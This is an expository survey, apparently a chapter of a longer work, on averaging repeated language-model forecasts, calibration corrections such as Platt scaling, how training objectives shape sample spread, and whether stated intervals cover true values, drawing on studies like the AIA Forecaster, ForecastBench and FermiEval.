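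Averaging the runs gives a squared error lower than the average error of single runs by the variance of their reports. This is true whatever the outcome, and would be true even if the runs reported random numbers. A gain from averaging therefore shows only how noisy single runs were, and is not evidence that the spread measures uncertainty about the world. Here the gain of 0.0042 implies that reports on the same question typically differed from their mean by six or seven percentage points.

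That variance is less than 4% of a single run's squared error. Part of the other 96% is unavoidable, because even a perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0.21 on events with a true chance of 70%. The figure therefore isn't comparable with the 0.906 that Fortuna and Bertalanič found for Fermi estimates, where the right answer is a fixed number.

The median can do worse than a typical run, as it sometimes did on estimates of quantities. Suppose three runs give probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0.

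| Forecast | Squared error if the event happens | Squared error if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Average of the three runs' errors | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Mean, 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

If the event happens, the median does worse than a typical run. If it doesn't, the median does best. To see which is the better bet, suppose the true chance of the event is q. The expected Brier score of a forecast f is

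q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The first term is the same for every forecast, so the forecast nearer to q is better. Here the median (0.1) is better if the true chance q is below 0.25, the midpoint between the two forecasts, and the mean (0.4) is better if q is above 0.25.

The choice then depends on why one run returned 1.0. It may have found an announcement that the others missed, or it may have misread the question. Misreading is common enough that developers warn each other about it. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, developers repeatedly mention bots that mistook an open question for a settled one and submitted a near-certain forecast.

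With human forecasters the median has a clearer advantage. The ForecastBench surveys cover the same 498 questions.

| Forecasters | Average number per question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 49 | 0.1586 | 0.1450 |
| Superforecasters | 8 | 0.1123 | 0.1110 |
| Runs of the AIA Forecaster | 10 | 0.1140 | 0.1138 |

One reason is that probabilities can't go above 100% or below 0%. Suppose the right forecast is 95%. One person reports it, and two others err by equal amounts on the log-odds scale, reporting 79% and 99%. The median of the three is 95% but the mean is 91%, because the low forecast is off by 16 percentage points and the high one by only 4. The public's forecasts presumably contain many such errors, as well as careless answers. The ten runs contain few enough that the choice between mean and median hardly matters, and the difference of 0.0002 between the two is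 too small to favour either.

### How many runs are enough

As with the Fermi estimates, averaging n independent runs reduces only the random part of the expected squared error, which falls to 1/n of its value for a single run. So n runs give a fraction 1 − 1/n of the maximum possible improvement from averaging.

| Runs | Share of the possible gain over one run |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
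| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 15 | 93% |
| 50 | 98% |

Alur and colleagues generated 50 forecasts for each of 1,610 market questions and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them. The score improved sharply from one run to five, then modestly up to fifteen. They chose ten runs as a cautious standard. On the ForecastBench questions, going from five runs to ten would improve the score by only about 0.0005.

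Averaging also makes the score more repeatable. By a rough calculation from the spread above, luck moves a single run's score by about 0.002 even over 498 questions, which is half the gain from averaging ten runs. Anyone who compares two forecasting systems using one run of each can easily mistake luck for skill. Alur and colleagues warn that most earlier comparisons ignored this source of error.

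Running the model more times can't add evidence that every run lacks. On 64 live market questions, whose outcomes were not yet known, the system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. On the older ForecastBench questions, search improved the score less, from 0.1230 to 0.1140, but this was still about twice the gain from ten runs.

### Pushing the average away from 50%

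The averaged forecasts were too cautious, partly because the single runs were already too cautious. When asked whether a swimming world record would stand for another month, o3 reached 98%, then lowered its forecast to 97% to allow for unlikely surprises. Alur and colleagues suspect that post-training causes this hedging.

Averaging can add more. As the example with 95% showed, errors near the ends of the scale drag the mean towards the middle. The mean also fails to add up separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two runs both start from 50%, and each finds a different, independent fact that raises its forecast to 70%. Someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and arrive at 84%. The mean is still 70%. (If both runs read the same article, 70% is right.)

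The correction multiplies the log-odds of the average by a constant:

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = √3 × log(p/(1 − p))

This is a simple form of Platt scaling, a standard way of adjusting probabilities. Neyman and Roughgarden proposed the factor √3, about 1.73, in 2022. Alur and colleagues adopted it unchanged to avoid tuning the system to its own test. The last column follows from the rule that the nearer forecast wins.

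| Average of the runs | After the correction | The correction helps if such events happen more often than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | – |
| 60% | 67% | 63% |
| 70% | 81% | 76% |
| 80% | 92% | 86% |
| 90% | 98% | 94% |

Applying the correction to the plain mean improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. This gain is larger than the gain from averaging, and the correction needs no further runs. Most of the gain came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. The correction worsens forecasts on the wrong side of 50%, so it helps only a forecaster that is usually on the right side.

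The best factor depends on the questions. The researchers first fitted it to ForecastBench, leaving out each question in turn and testing on it, and the score was 0.1071. When they fitted it to a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, so nearly half of the gain disappeared.

The corrected score is slightly better than the superforecasters' median score of 0.1110, but the difference could be due to chance. Superforecasters' forecasts also improve when they are pushed toward 0 or 1, so Alur and colleagues adjusted them by the factor that improved their score most, 1.72, and the system still scored better. Metaculus distrusts such comparisons because most of the events had already happened when the system forecast them, and a search can return a page updated after the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked later information. Dropping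 every result that their checker flagged raised the score of an uncorrected version only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

Later evidence suggests that users shouldn't assume the √3 factor will improve a forecast. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied it to single runs of GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, and the Brier score got 1.7% worse. The newer model may hedge less, and its prompt warned that the scoring would penalize overconfidence. The correction can also magnify the noise in any single run. If a model's reports on a question average 80% and one run says 90%, the correction turns that 90% into 98%. Averaging the runs first removes most of the noise, but Yuan and colleagues don't report what the correction does to the average of their ten runs.

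Some forecasters need the opposite correction, towards 50%. In *CHAIN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested older models that answered without searching. One of their comparison methods always moves forecasts towards 50%, by an amount that depends on past errors. It improved DeepSeek-V3's average Brier score across eight sets of questions from 0.244 to 0.236. The model had little accuracy to lose from this correction, because its original score was barely better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get.

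So both the direction and the size of the correction have to come from past outcomes. The Metaculus review reports that a fitted version of Platt scaling improved tournament bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, a larger improvement than the AIA Forecaster got from ten runs.

### A supervisor that checks the disagreements

Averaging gives a run that found the decisive article the same weight as a run that missed it. A supervisor model that reads the reasons from all ten runs could in principle tell them apart. Alur and colleagues tested three versions of such a supervisor on the 498 questions.

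| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Supervisor finds disagreements and searches for evidence on them | 0.1125 |
| Supervisor reads the ten forecasts and gives its own | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor picks one of the ten | 0.1191 |
| One run | 0.1199 |

The single-run score is 0.1199 here and was 0.1182 in the earlier comparison. Both come from picking runs at random, and chance could produce a difference of that size. Still, the difference means that scores from the two comparisons shouldn't be treated as if they came from the same experiment.

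According to Alur and colleagues, a supervisor that only weighs up the existing forecasts is substantially less accurate than a simple average, because it gives too much weight to outliers. The version that picks a single run chose one of the three worst, or one tied with them, on 7.2% of the questions.

The successful version has a narrower task. It lists the points on which the runs disagree, such as the correct base rate, and searches for answers. It then proposes a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction. The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the mean. Using disagreement between the runs to decide what to look up is arguably better than using it to measure uncertainty.

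It is less clear how much the supervisor improves on a plain mean. The table has no score for the mean of the same runs. The mean in the earlier comparison scored 0.1140, which would make the gain 0.0015, but the paper also gives 0.1159 for what appears to be the same setup without a supervisor. The paper reports 0.1076 both for the corrected plain mean and for the complete system, which includes the supervisor, so on those figures the supervisor added nothing after the correction.

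Yuan and colleagues offer some support for supervisors trained on outcomes. They trained a small open model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts using the reasons behind them. Given ten runs on the same question, the trained model lowered the Brier score by 8.9% relative to a single run, compared with 6.6% for the plain mean of ten. A version given only the probabilities for a group of related questions lowered it by only 2.7%. When they asked GPT-5.1, without training, to make its forecasts for related questions agree, the score got 4.0% worse.

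### Repeating the experiment with other models

Two studies from 2026 also measured the gain from averaging alone. Yuan and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 with search ten times on 1,587 ForecastBench questions, all published after the model's training data ended. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 five times without search on 1,024 questions from eight sources. The last column shows how far a run typically is from the model's long-run average on the question, estimated by applying the identity to each result.

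| Study | One run | Mean | Reduction | Typical deviation of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, o3, ten runs | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | 3.6% | 7 points |
| Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.1, ten runs | 0.1517 | 0.1417 | 6.6% | 11 points |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3, five runs | 0.2347 | 0.2307 | 1.7% | 7 points |

Liu and colleagues' gain of 0.0040 from repeated forecasts with DeepSeek-V3 is almost the same as the AIA Forecaster's. They conclude that repetition brings only small improvements, but the gain looks small because DeepSeek-V3's errors were twice as large to begin with, and nearly all of that error was common to the five runs. Their own system, CHAIN, links news reports into chains of cause and effect and bases part of its forecast on those chains. It reached 0.1989 with the same number of model calls but about five times as much text.

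The larger gain for GPT-5.1 means that its single runs were noisier, not that averaging worked better on them.

In Yuan and colleagues' test, averaging also affected how consistent the forecasts were with each other. A model that answers each question separately can give contradictory forecasts, such as a 40% chance that a candidate wins by at least one point and a 50% chance that the same candidate wins by at least five. The researchers wrote related versions of each question and measured three kinds of contradiction.

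| Requirement | One run | Mean of ten | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% (squared error) | 0.047 | 0.011 | −76% |
| A full set of alternatives adds up to 100% (squared error) | 0.224 | 0.176 | −21% |
| A broader event is at least as likely as a narrower one (size of violation) | 0.019 | 0.009 | −53% |

In the first row, the sum of the two probabilities typically differed from 100% by 22 percentage points with one run and by 11 with ten. Averaging ten runs reduces the random part of the squared error to a tenth and leaves the rest unchanged, so the random part must have been about 85% of the squared error in the first row, but only about a quarter in the second. When GPT-5.1 assesses several alternatives one at a time, the sum of its probabilities differs from 100% by some 40 points even after averaging, and another thousand runs would hardly change that.

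A user can find part of the model's systematic error without waiting for the outcome by asking about an event and its opposite, ten times each, and checking whether the two probabilities add up to 100%. The check can't find all of the error, because probabilities of 30% and 70% add up to 100% even if both are wrong.

### What tournament winners do

Metaculus runs regular tournaments in which bots forecast real events before they happen, so later news can't leak into the answers. Successful bots have commonly used repeated calls from early on. In a survey covering the tournament at the end of 2024, Metaculus heard from the developers of thirteen bots with positive scores. Most of these bots called a model repeatedly and took the mean or median, and only one used a model that had been fine-tuned, or trained further for the task.

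The organizers' own simple bots also combine several forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, according to Metaculus, they did one internet search, ran a simple prompt five times using those search results, and submitted a combination of the five forecasts. The AIA Forecaster's runs search separately, which costs more but allows them to make different mistakes about the evidence.

Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* covers the autumn 2025 tournament, with answers from 29 prize winners and 10 other developers. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86% of the winners combined several forecasts, which would be 25 of the 29. It gives no matching figure for the others, so the survey can't show that combining forecasts distinguished the winners from them. Several developers said they regretted cutting the number of forecasts per question to save money.

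Winners also made more model calls per question (about 28, compared with 7 for the rest), but they usually divided the calls among research, forecasting, criticism and combining the results. The review recommends three to seven runs, preferably from different model families.

Only 38% of the winners set a maximum and minimum for their forecasts, but those who did tended to score higher than the other winners. A bot can set these limits and still follow the advice to push forecasts away from 50%. The push mostly affects forecasts in the middle range, while the limits protect against the rare run that is almost certain and wrong, since one such mistake can erase a season's gains.

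Metaculus also compares a team of the best bots with a team of professional forecasters. The bot team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* put the latest gap at 1.25 points, too small to distinguish from a tie. But nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than the professionals, perhaps because bots built by different people on different models share fewer errors than ten runs of one system.

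## How the training objective sets the spread of samples

Separate runs of the AIA Forecaster typically differ by several percentage points on the same event. Whether that is too much or too little depends on how developers trained the model. A model trained to predict recorded outcomes does best when its draws vary as much as the outcomes do, whereas one rewarded for accurate probabilities does best when every draw based on the same evidence gives the same probability.

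### The ideal spread for each kind of training

Suppose a baker sells 80 loaves on half of all Saturdays and 120 on the other half, and a model sees nothing that would tell them apart. Developers train it to write the number sold, using the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct text. If the number y occurs with probability p(y) and the model gives it probability q(y), then

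average loss = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

The loss is lowest when q equals p. Because log t is never greater than t − 1,

Σ p(y) log(q(y)/p(y)) ≤ Σ p(y) (q(y)/p(y) − 1) = Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) = 0

The left-hand side is the amount by which q would improve on p, so no q can have a lower loss than p, and only q = p can match it. For the baker, giving 50% to each number has a loss of 0.69, while giving 70% to one and 30% to the other has a loss of 0.78. A model that always wrote the average, 100, would have an infinite loss because it would give zero probability to the numbers that do occur. Samples from the ideal model are therefore distributed like real sales, with a standard deviation of 20 loaves.

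Rewarding a model for the probability it reports leads to a different ideal. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, a method for training forecasting agents, define a scoring rule as strictly proper if reporting the true probabilities always has a better expected score than reporting anything else. The Brier score is one example. Suppose an event has probability q given the evidence, and the model's reports have mean m and variance v. Then

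expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (m − q)² + v

The expected score is lowest when m equals q and v is zero, and spread raises it by exactly v. On an event with a 70% chance, a model that always reports 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while one that reports 60% half the time and 80% half the time has an expected score of 0.22. Always reporting q is optimal under every strictly proper rule, because any other report has a worse expected score, and so does any mixture that includes one.

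Runs that search separately may find different evidence, and then the best probability for each to report differs too. Ye and colleagues split a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, caused by evidence it didn't find, and a reporting gap, caused by reporting a probability that doesn't fit the evidence it did find. If one run finds a decisive announcement and another misses it, the first may report 95% and the second 60%, both with a reporting gap of zero. Both gaps are zero for every run only if every run finds all the relevant evidence, and then the reports agree.

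### Models trained to write numbers

Text-to-text regression applies cross-entropy training to numerical prediction. The model reads a description and writes a number digit by digit. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, studied the number-writing part separately, by attaching a small text generator to an ordinary neural network. They proved that it can learn a smooth distribution of almost any shape, with an error of roughly

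error ≈ (2^(−2k)/12) × ∫ f′(y)² dy + 2^k/N

where f is the true density, f′ its slope, k the number of binary digits and N the number of training examples. More digits divide the range into finer bins, which shrinks the first term, but each bin then contains fewer examples, which raises the second. With 16,384 examples from a bell curve, about five digits, or 32 bins, worked best. With 1,024 examples and more than nine digits, the model did better than the formula predicts, probably because it learned a smooth curve instead of copying the gaps in the data.

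In Song and Bahri's tests, the error of the mean rose with the number of draws, because the model occasionally generated an absurdly large number and a larger sample was more likely to contain one. Training the model to write each number several times and taking a majority vote on each digit reduced the problem.

A lower temperature also removes stray numbers, but it narrows the distribution that the model was trained to match. Song and Bahri found that a temperature of about 1.0 generally reproduced the true distribution best.

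Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression*, used the method to predict how efficiently Google's computing clusters would run. A simulation takes 1 to 18 hours to produce one efficiency figure. Their model has only 60 million parameters and takes a long text description of the cluster as input. For each prediction, they drew 128 samples, discarded values outside the possible range, and used the mean to minimize squared error or the median when ranking mattered. The rank correlation with the true values averaged about 0.9.

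They also report a "high correlation" between the variance of the draws and the squared error, which suggests that the draws scattered more where the prediction was worse. This is encouraging, but the evidence is a scatter plot from one training run on one cluster, and they give no correlation coefficient. Even a strong correlation would not show whether the draws were scattered widely enough.

Even the ideal spread depends on what the description includes. If the baker sells 120 loaves when there is a market in the square and 80 when there is not, a prompt that mentions the market reduces the ideal spread from 20 loaves to zero. Akhauri and colleagues express the variance of the outcome given a partial description as the sum of the average variance that would remain with a full description and the variance that the missing details would explain.

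Taking the median of many draws does not make up for a model that has learned little. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) predicted how much memory programs would use, also by taking the median of 128 draws. Two small general-purpose language models, from the Llama and Qwen families, reached rank correlations of only 0.17 and 0.15 after training on the task. They often wrote units or malformed numbers. A model with a special vocabulary for digits reached 0.90.

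### Rewarding accuracy after training on outcomes

Song and Bahri left open how reward-based training would affect such models. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, tested this by first training number-writing models on outcomes and then rewarding them for low squared error. If draws have mean m and variance v, and the outcome has mean μ, the expected squared error of a draw is the variance of the outcome plus (m − μ)² + v. The expected reward is therefore highest when every draw equals μ. For the baker, the model would do best by always answering 100, a number that never occurs, instead of mixing 80 and 120.

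The draws did become more concentrated. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, the entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how widely it distributes probability, fell by more than half. Across 100 datasets, with 128 draws per prediction, the typical forecast error also fell, from 0.548 to 0.519 for the median and from 0.533 to 0.515 for the mean. The median and mean moved closer together, as expected with narrower samples.

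When Chen and colleagues kept only the draw closest to the true value, the reward-trained model was better with one draw, but the original model overtook it as the number of draws grew. The original model still produced values that the reward-trained model, with its narrower distribution, had almost stopped producing. They warn that this kind of training tends to make the distribution too sharp, which makes it less useful as a measure of uncertainty.

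They also report that the reward-trained model's draws were, on average, closer to the true values. This measure is the first term of the CRPS without the second, so it does not reward spread. A model can improve on it by putting all its draws at its own median, so a better score does not show whether the intervals are right.

A similar change in training objective might contribute to chat models' poor results on number series in the LLMTime tests, although their developers rewarded answers that people liked rather than accurate numbers.

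### Bias, information and noise

Forecasters can have similar Brier scores for different reasons. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) introduces a statistical model, BIN, that separates three of them. Bias is a tendency to report probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is variation in the forecasts that correlates with the outcomes, and noise is variation that does not.

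In their example, someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters predict the chance of two heads. A forecaster who hears the result of the first toss reports 50% after heads and 0% after tails. The variance of these reports and their covariance with the outcome are both 0.0625, so all the variation is information.

Another forecaster hears the results of two tosses and believes both count, but one toss is unrelated. They report 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. The variance of their forecasts is 0.1875, but the covariance with the outcome is still 0.0625, so the remaining 0.125 of the variance is noise.

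For real events, the BIN model assumes that a hidden quantity Z, the sum of all relevant signals, decides the outcome, and that the event happens if Z is above zero. The forecaster has an imperfect reading of it, R. Both follow bell curves, and

bias = mean of R − mean of Z
information = covariance of R and Z
noise = variance of R − covariance of R and Z

The forecaster converts R into a probability without knowing that R contains bias or noise. Researchers estimate bias, information and noise from forecasts on many events. To explain a difference in Brier score between two forecasters, they change these three values from one forecaster's to the other's, one at a time, and record how much the expected score changes at each step. The size of each change depends on the order, so they average over all six orders.

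Noise in this sense is different from the spread of repeated draws. If ten draws all depend on the same unrelated coin toss, their spread is zero, but each still contains noise of 0.125. If one draw reflects the result of the first toss and another reflects the result of the second, they can differ without either containing any noise.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging repeated draws from one model doesn't remove the noise those draws share, as with the Fermi estimates.

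### One model trained with five scoring rules

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether the choice of scoring rule matters when all the rules reward honest probabilities. They trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, each with a different rule as its reward. All five used the same training settings and the same 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. They tested each version on 965 other questions, with five draws per question at a temperature of 1.0.

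The prompt supplied the news summaries, so all five draws had the same evidence. The ideal spread was therefore zero under every rule.

Scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalize errors at different probabilities. If reports scatter slightly around the true probability q with variance v, the expected penalty is about v × w(q)/2, where w is the rule's weight function. For the Brier score, w is constant. For the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, w is 1/(q(1 − q)), so the penalty for scatter is 2.8 times as large at 10% as at 50%. The spherical score divides the probability given to what happened by the length of the whole forecast as a vector, and its penalty for scatter is about half as large at 10% as at 50%.

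The other two rules come from the beta family. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to low probabilities and penalizes scatter about twelve times as heavily at 10% as at 50%. Beta(8,8) gives most weight to probabilities near 50%, and its penalty for scatter at 10% is less than a thousandth of its penalty at 50%.

The table gives the Brier scores for one draw per question, for the median of five draws, and for the five draws scored separately, with their scores averaged. The last column is a rough estimate of how far a draw typically falls from the model's average on the same question. The estimate assumes that taking the median improves the score as much as taking the mean, which on average would remove four-fifths of the variance of a single draw.

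| Reward | One draw | Median of five | Five draws scored separately | Typical deviation of a draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1867 | 0.1788 | 0.1861 | 10 points |
| Logarithmic | 0.1665 | 0.1627 | 0.1653 | 6 points |
| Brier | 0.1655 | 0.1610 | 0.1648 | 7 points |
| Spherical | 0.1654 | 0.1648 | 0.1680 | 6 points |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1653 | 0.1645 | 0.1677 | 6 points |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1732 | 0.1701 | 0.1731 | 6 points |

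Training improved the score under every rule, and four of the five versions ended up close together. Their order is mostly due to chance. Beta(2,8) came first on the one-draw measure, and the Brier-trained version came first on the other two.

The median of five draws scored better than the average single draw for all six models. It improved the original model's score most, by 0.0073, compared with 0.0026 for the log-trained version and 0.0038 for the Brier-trained one. The original model gained the most because its draws were the most scattered.

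The BIN estimates differ more between the versions. The next table shows how much each component contributed to the improvement over the original model, as a percentage of that model's estimated Brier score. A negative number means the component made the score worse.

| Reward | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
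| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

The log-trained and Brier-trained versions both improved by about 10% in total. The log-trained version had the least noise of the five, while the Brier-trained version gained more from information. Among the four versions other than Beta(2,8), those whose scoring rules penalize scatter at low probabilities more heavily had less noise. The penalty may partly explain the differences in noise, since fewer than three in ten of the events happened, but four versions are too few to establish this.

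Beta(8,8) had higher estimated noise than the original model, but its draws seem to have been much less scattered, so noise and spread need separate names. Errors that all five draws share count as noise but don't add to the spread. The BIN model also measures noise on a stretched scale, where a given difference in percentage points counts for more near 0% and 100%.

These results come from one model, and Turtel and colleagues trained most versions only once, so a different random start might have changed the profiles. They repeated the training three times for the logarithmic and Brier rewards. The average Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.1651 and 0.1662, and which version did better depended on the run. The log-trained versions again had less noise and the Brier-trained versions had more information. The estimated probability of each difference was above 99.9%, but these estimates depend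 on the BIN model's assumptions.

For this comparison, the researchers averaged the five draws before estimating the noise, which removes most of the random variation between draws. The remaining difference was 2.3% of the Brier score, and much of it was therefore probably error that the draws shared.

### What reward training can and cannot correct

During training, the model made eight attempts at each question. The algorithm made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If all eight attempts report 80% for an event with a 50% chance, they receive the same score, so the model learns nothing directly from that question. Training on other questions may still correct the error. But because the model learns directly from a question only when its attempts differ, progress on that question can stall once they agree, even on a wrong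 number.

Details of the algorithm can also shift the target. The standard version subtracts the group's average score and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, but Turtel and colleagues skipped the division. Ye and colleagues prove that dividing can move the target away from the true probability. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the reports scatter narrowly around 70%. Their Brier scores vary more than twice as much when the event fails to happen as when it happens, so the division shrinks the training signal more when the event fails to happen. By Ye and colleagues' formula, the target moves to about 84%.

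In their experiments, the division worsened probability scores but hardly changed how often the most likely outcome was right. Chen and colleagues found that the division was also the main reason one of their two training algorithms was worse than the other at predicting numbers.

In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, every version of the model forecast the same events from the same evidence, but the typical deviation of a draw fell from about 10 points to 6 or 7 after training. Some of that fall may be because forecasts moved towards lower probabilities, where they have less room to vary. Either way, changing the reward did not change how likely the events were, so the spread can't be a property of the events alone.

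So if one service's forecasts vary by 10 points and another's by 6, a user can't conclude that the second service has better evidence or that the event is more predictable.

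## FermiEval: intervals that are too narrow, and how past outcomes correct them

Because the spread of the draws depends heavily on training, a user may prefer to ask the model directly for an interval, which takes only one answer: "Give a range with a 90% chance of containing next month's sales." In Brenne and Meske's test, such intervals accounted for some of the error that the draws shared but were still too narrow, and larger tests have found the same.

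### Stated intervals on Fermi problems

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested the intervals that language models state, using FermiEval, a set of 1,000 questions from the Science Olympiad. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the answer is about 10¹³. The model replies with two whole numbers, L and U, which give the interval from 10ᴸ to 10ᵁ. The researchers used 500 questions to fit corrections and the other 500 for testing. Their main models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a low-cost version of Grok, which are now old.

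On average, the models' 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time. Requesting a higher confidence level hardly helped. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time when it was prompted for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals, and 64% for 99% intervals.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model infers a distribution for the answer but, in each reply, treats one section of it as the whole. If that section holds 65% of the probability, a model asked for a 99% interval gives the middle 99% of the section, which holds 64% of the full distribution. A 90% interval produced the same way holds 58.5%. Even if the full distribution were right, coverage would be only about six percentage points higher for the 99% intervals than for the 90% intervals. GPT-4o mini's figures roughly fit this account, but they would fit just as well if the model used the same interval width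 at every confidence level.

If the account is right, repeated sampling can correct the narrow intervals. The section starts at a random point each time, so the stated bounds differ between replies. For a 90% interval, the user takes the 5% quantile of all the lower bounds and the 95% quantile of all the upper bounds.

This works because the 5% quantile of the lower bounds falls at the 5% point of the full distribution, where the lower end of a 90% interval should be. For example, a section covering 65% of the distribution can start anywhere from 0% to 35%. The lower bound lies 5% of the way into the section, 3.25 points after its start, so the lower bounds are spread evenly from 3.25% to 38.25%. Their 5% quantile is 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5%. The result is the same for a section of any length. Taking the medians of the lower and upper bounds would not help, because the interval would run from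 20.75% to 79.25% and still hold only 58.5% of the distribution.

As the section gets shorter, each bound becomes more like a draw from the full distribution, and the method becomes taking the quantiles of repeated draws. Epstein and colleagues prove that the method works under their assumptions but don't report testing it. Even if it works, it would only recover the distribution the model inferred, and if that distribution were centred in the wrong place, the intervals would still miss the true value.

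### Forecasts of real quantities

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the world's silver supply shortfall in 2025. The questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. Eleven models could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025 before they answered. None reached 90% coverage. The table lists eight of them, including the best and the worst.

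| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when it was over 100,000. Coverage also fell when the prompt didn't specify a confidence level, from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

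Models did much worse on population statistics. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models 400 questions, such as what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. More reasoning didn't consistently help. The wording may have contributed, since at least some prompts asked for a "95% confidence interval". In a survey report, that phrase usually covers only the error from questioning a limited number of people, which is often tiny. A model that followed this convention would leave out most of its own uncertainty.

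Intervals that are too narrow can still be informative if they get wider when the estimate is worse. Qin and Andriushchenko found that this happened with every model, though to very different degrees. Part of the trend, however, arises because they measured error as the distance from the interval's midpoint to the true value. The midpoint of an interval from 10 to 1,000 is 505. If the true value is 100, the error is 405%, even if the model's best guess was exactly 100. Wide intervals therefore tend to have large errors by construction. Measuring error from the median, which the prompt also asked each model for, would have been a fairer test.

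*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) avoided the midpoint problem by asking models for a whole distribution for each of 178 statistics. The models' errors were larger where their stated uncertainty was larger on health data, but this relationship was unreliable on company finances and salaries. Prompting for the distribution in different ways made little difference.

### Stated intervals compared with repeated draws

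No study appears to have compared the coverage of stated intervals with that of quantiles from repeated draws on the same numerical questions. Epstein and colleagues designed such a test but dropped it because of the cost of sampling.

The researchers did run a close substitute for repeated sampling on GPT-4o mini. They asked the model for the power of ten as a single whole number and read the probabilities it gave to possible first tokens. These probabilities are roughly the frequencies that a very large number of draws would give. They then collected the most probable numbers until their total probability reached the target, and used the lowest and highest of these numbers as the ends of the interval.

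To grade the intervals, they used the Winkler score, for which lower is better:

score = width + (2/α) × distance from the answer to the nearer end, if the answer is outside

Here α is 1 minus the confidence level, and the unit is a power of ten. The penalty for missing by one power of ten is 20 points at the 90% level and 200 at the 99% level.

| Level requested | Coverage: stated interval | Coverage: token probabilities | Score: stated interval | Score: token probabilities |
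|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

The token probabilities gave much better coverage at every level, but at 90% their score was worse despite the better coverage. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model could reason briefly before stating an interval but not before giving a single number. The method can also include a temperature fitted on the training questions, and it's unclear from the paper whether these coverage figures do.

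Studies of human behaviour suggest the opposite. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared two ways of predicting how a group of people would respond: prompting a model many times for individual responses, and asking it once for the whole distribution. On nine tasks, most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when asked for the whole distribution. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) gives an extreme example of how little repeated answers can vary. Researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B 300 times to name one destination for a flight from Indianapolis, and it named only two different places. When they asked once for a distribution, it listed 35. The example does not show which distribution was closer to real travel.

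These results don't show which method is better for forecasts, because a distribution of travellers' choices describes differences between people rather than the forecaster's uncertainty, which is what a forecast interval describes.

The two approaches can also be combined by asking the model for its confidence several times and averaging the answers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this usually worked better than asking once on questions with free-text answers. On one set of questions, however, it worsened the calibration of DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. The paper suggests that when a model is usually right, a few inconsistent samples can pull its average confidence too low.

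### Finding doubtful answers and setting a width

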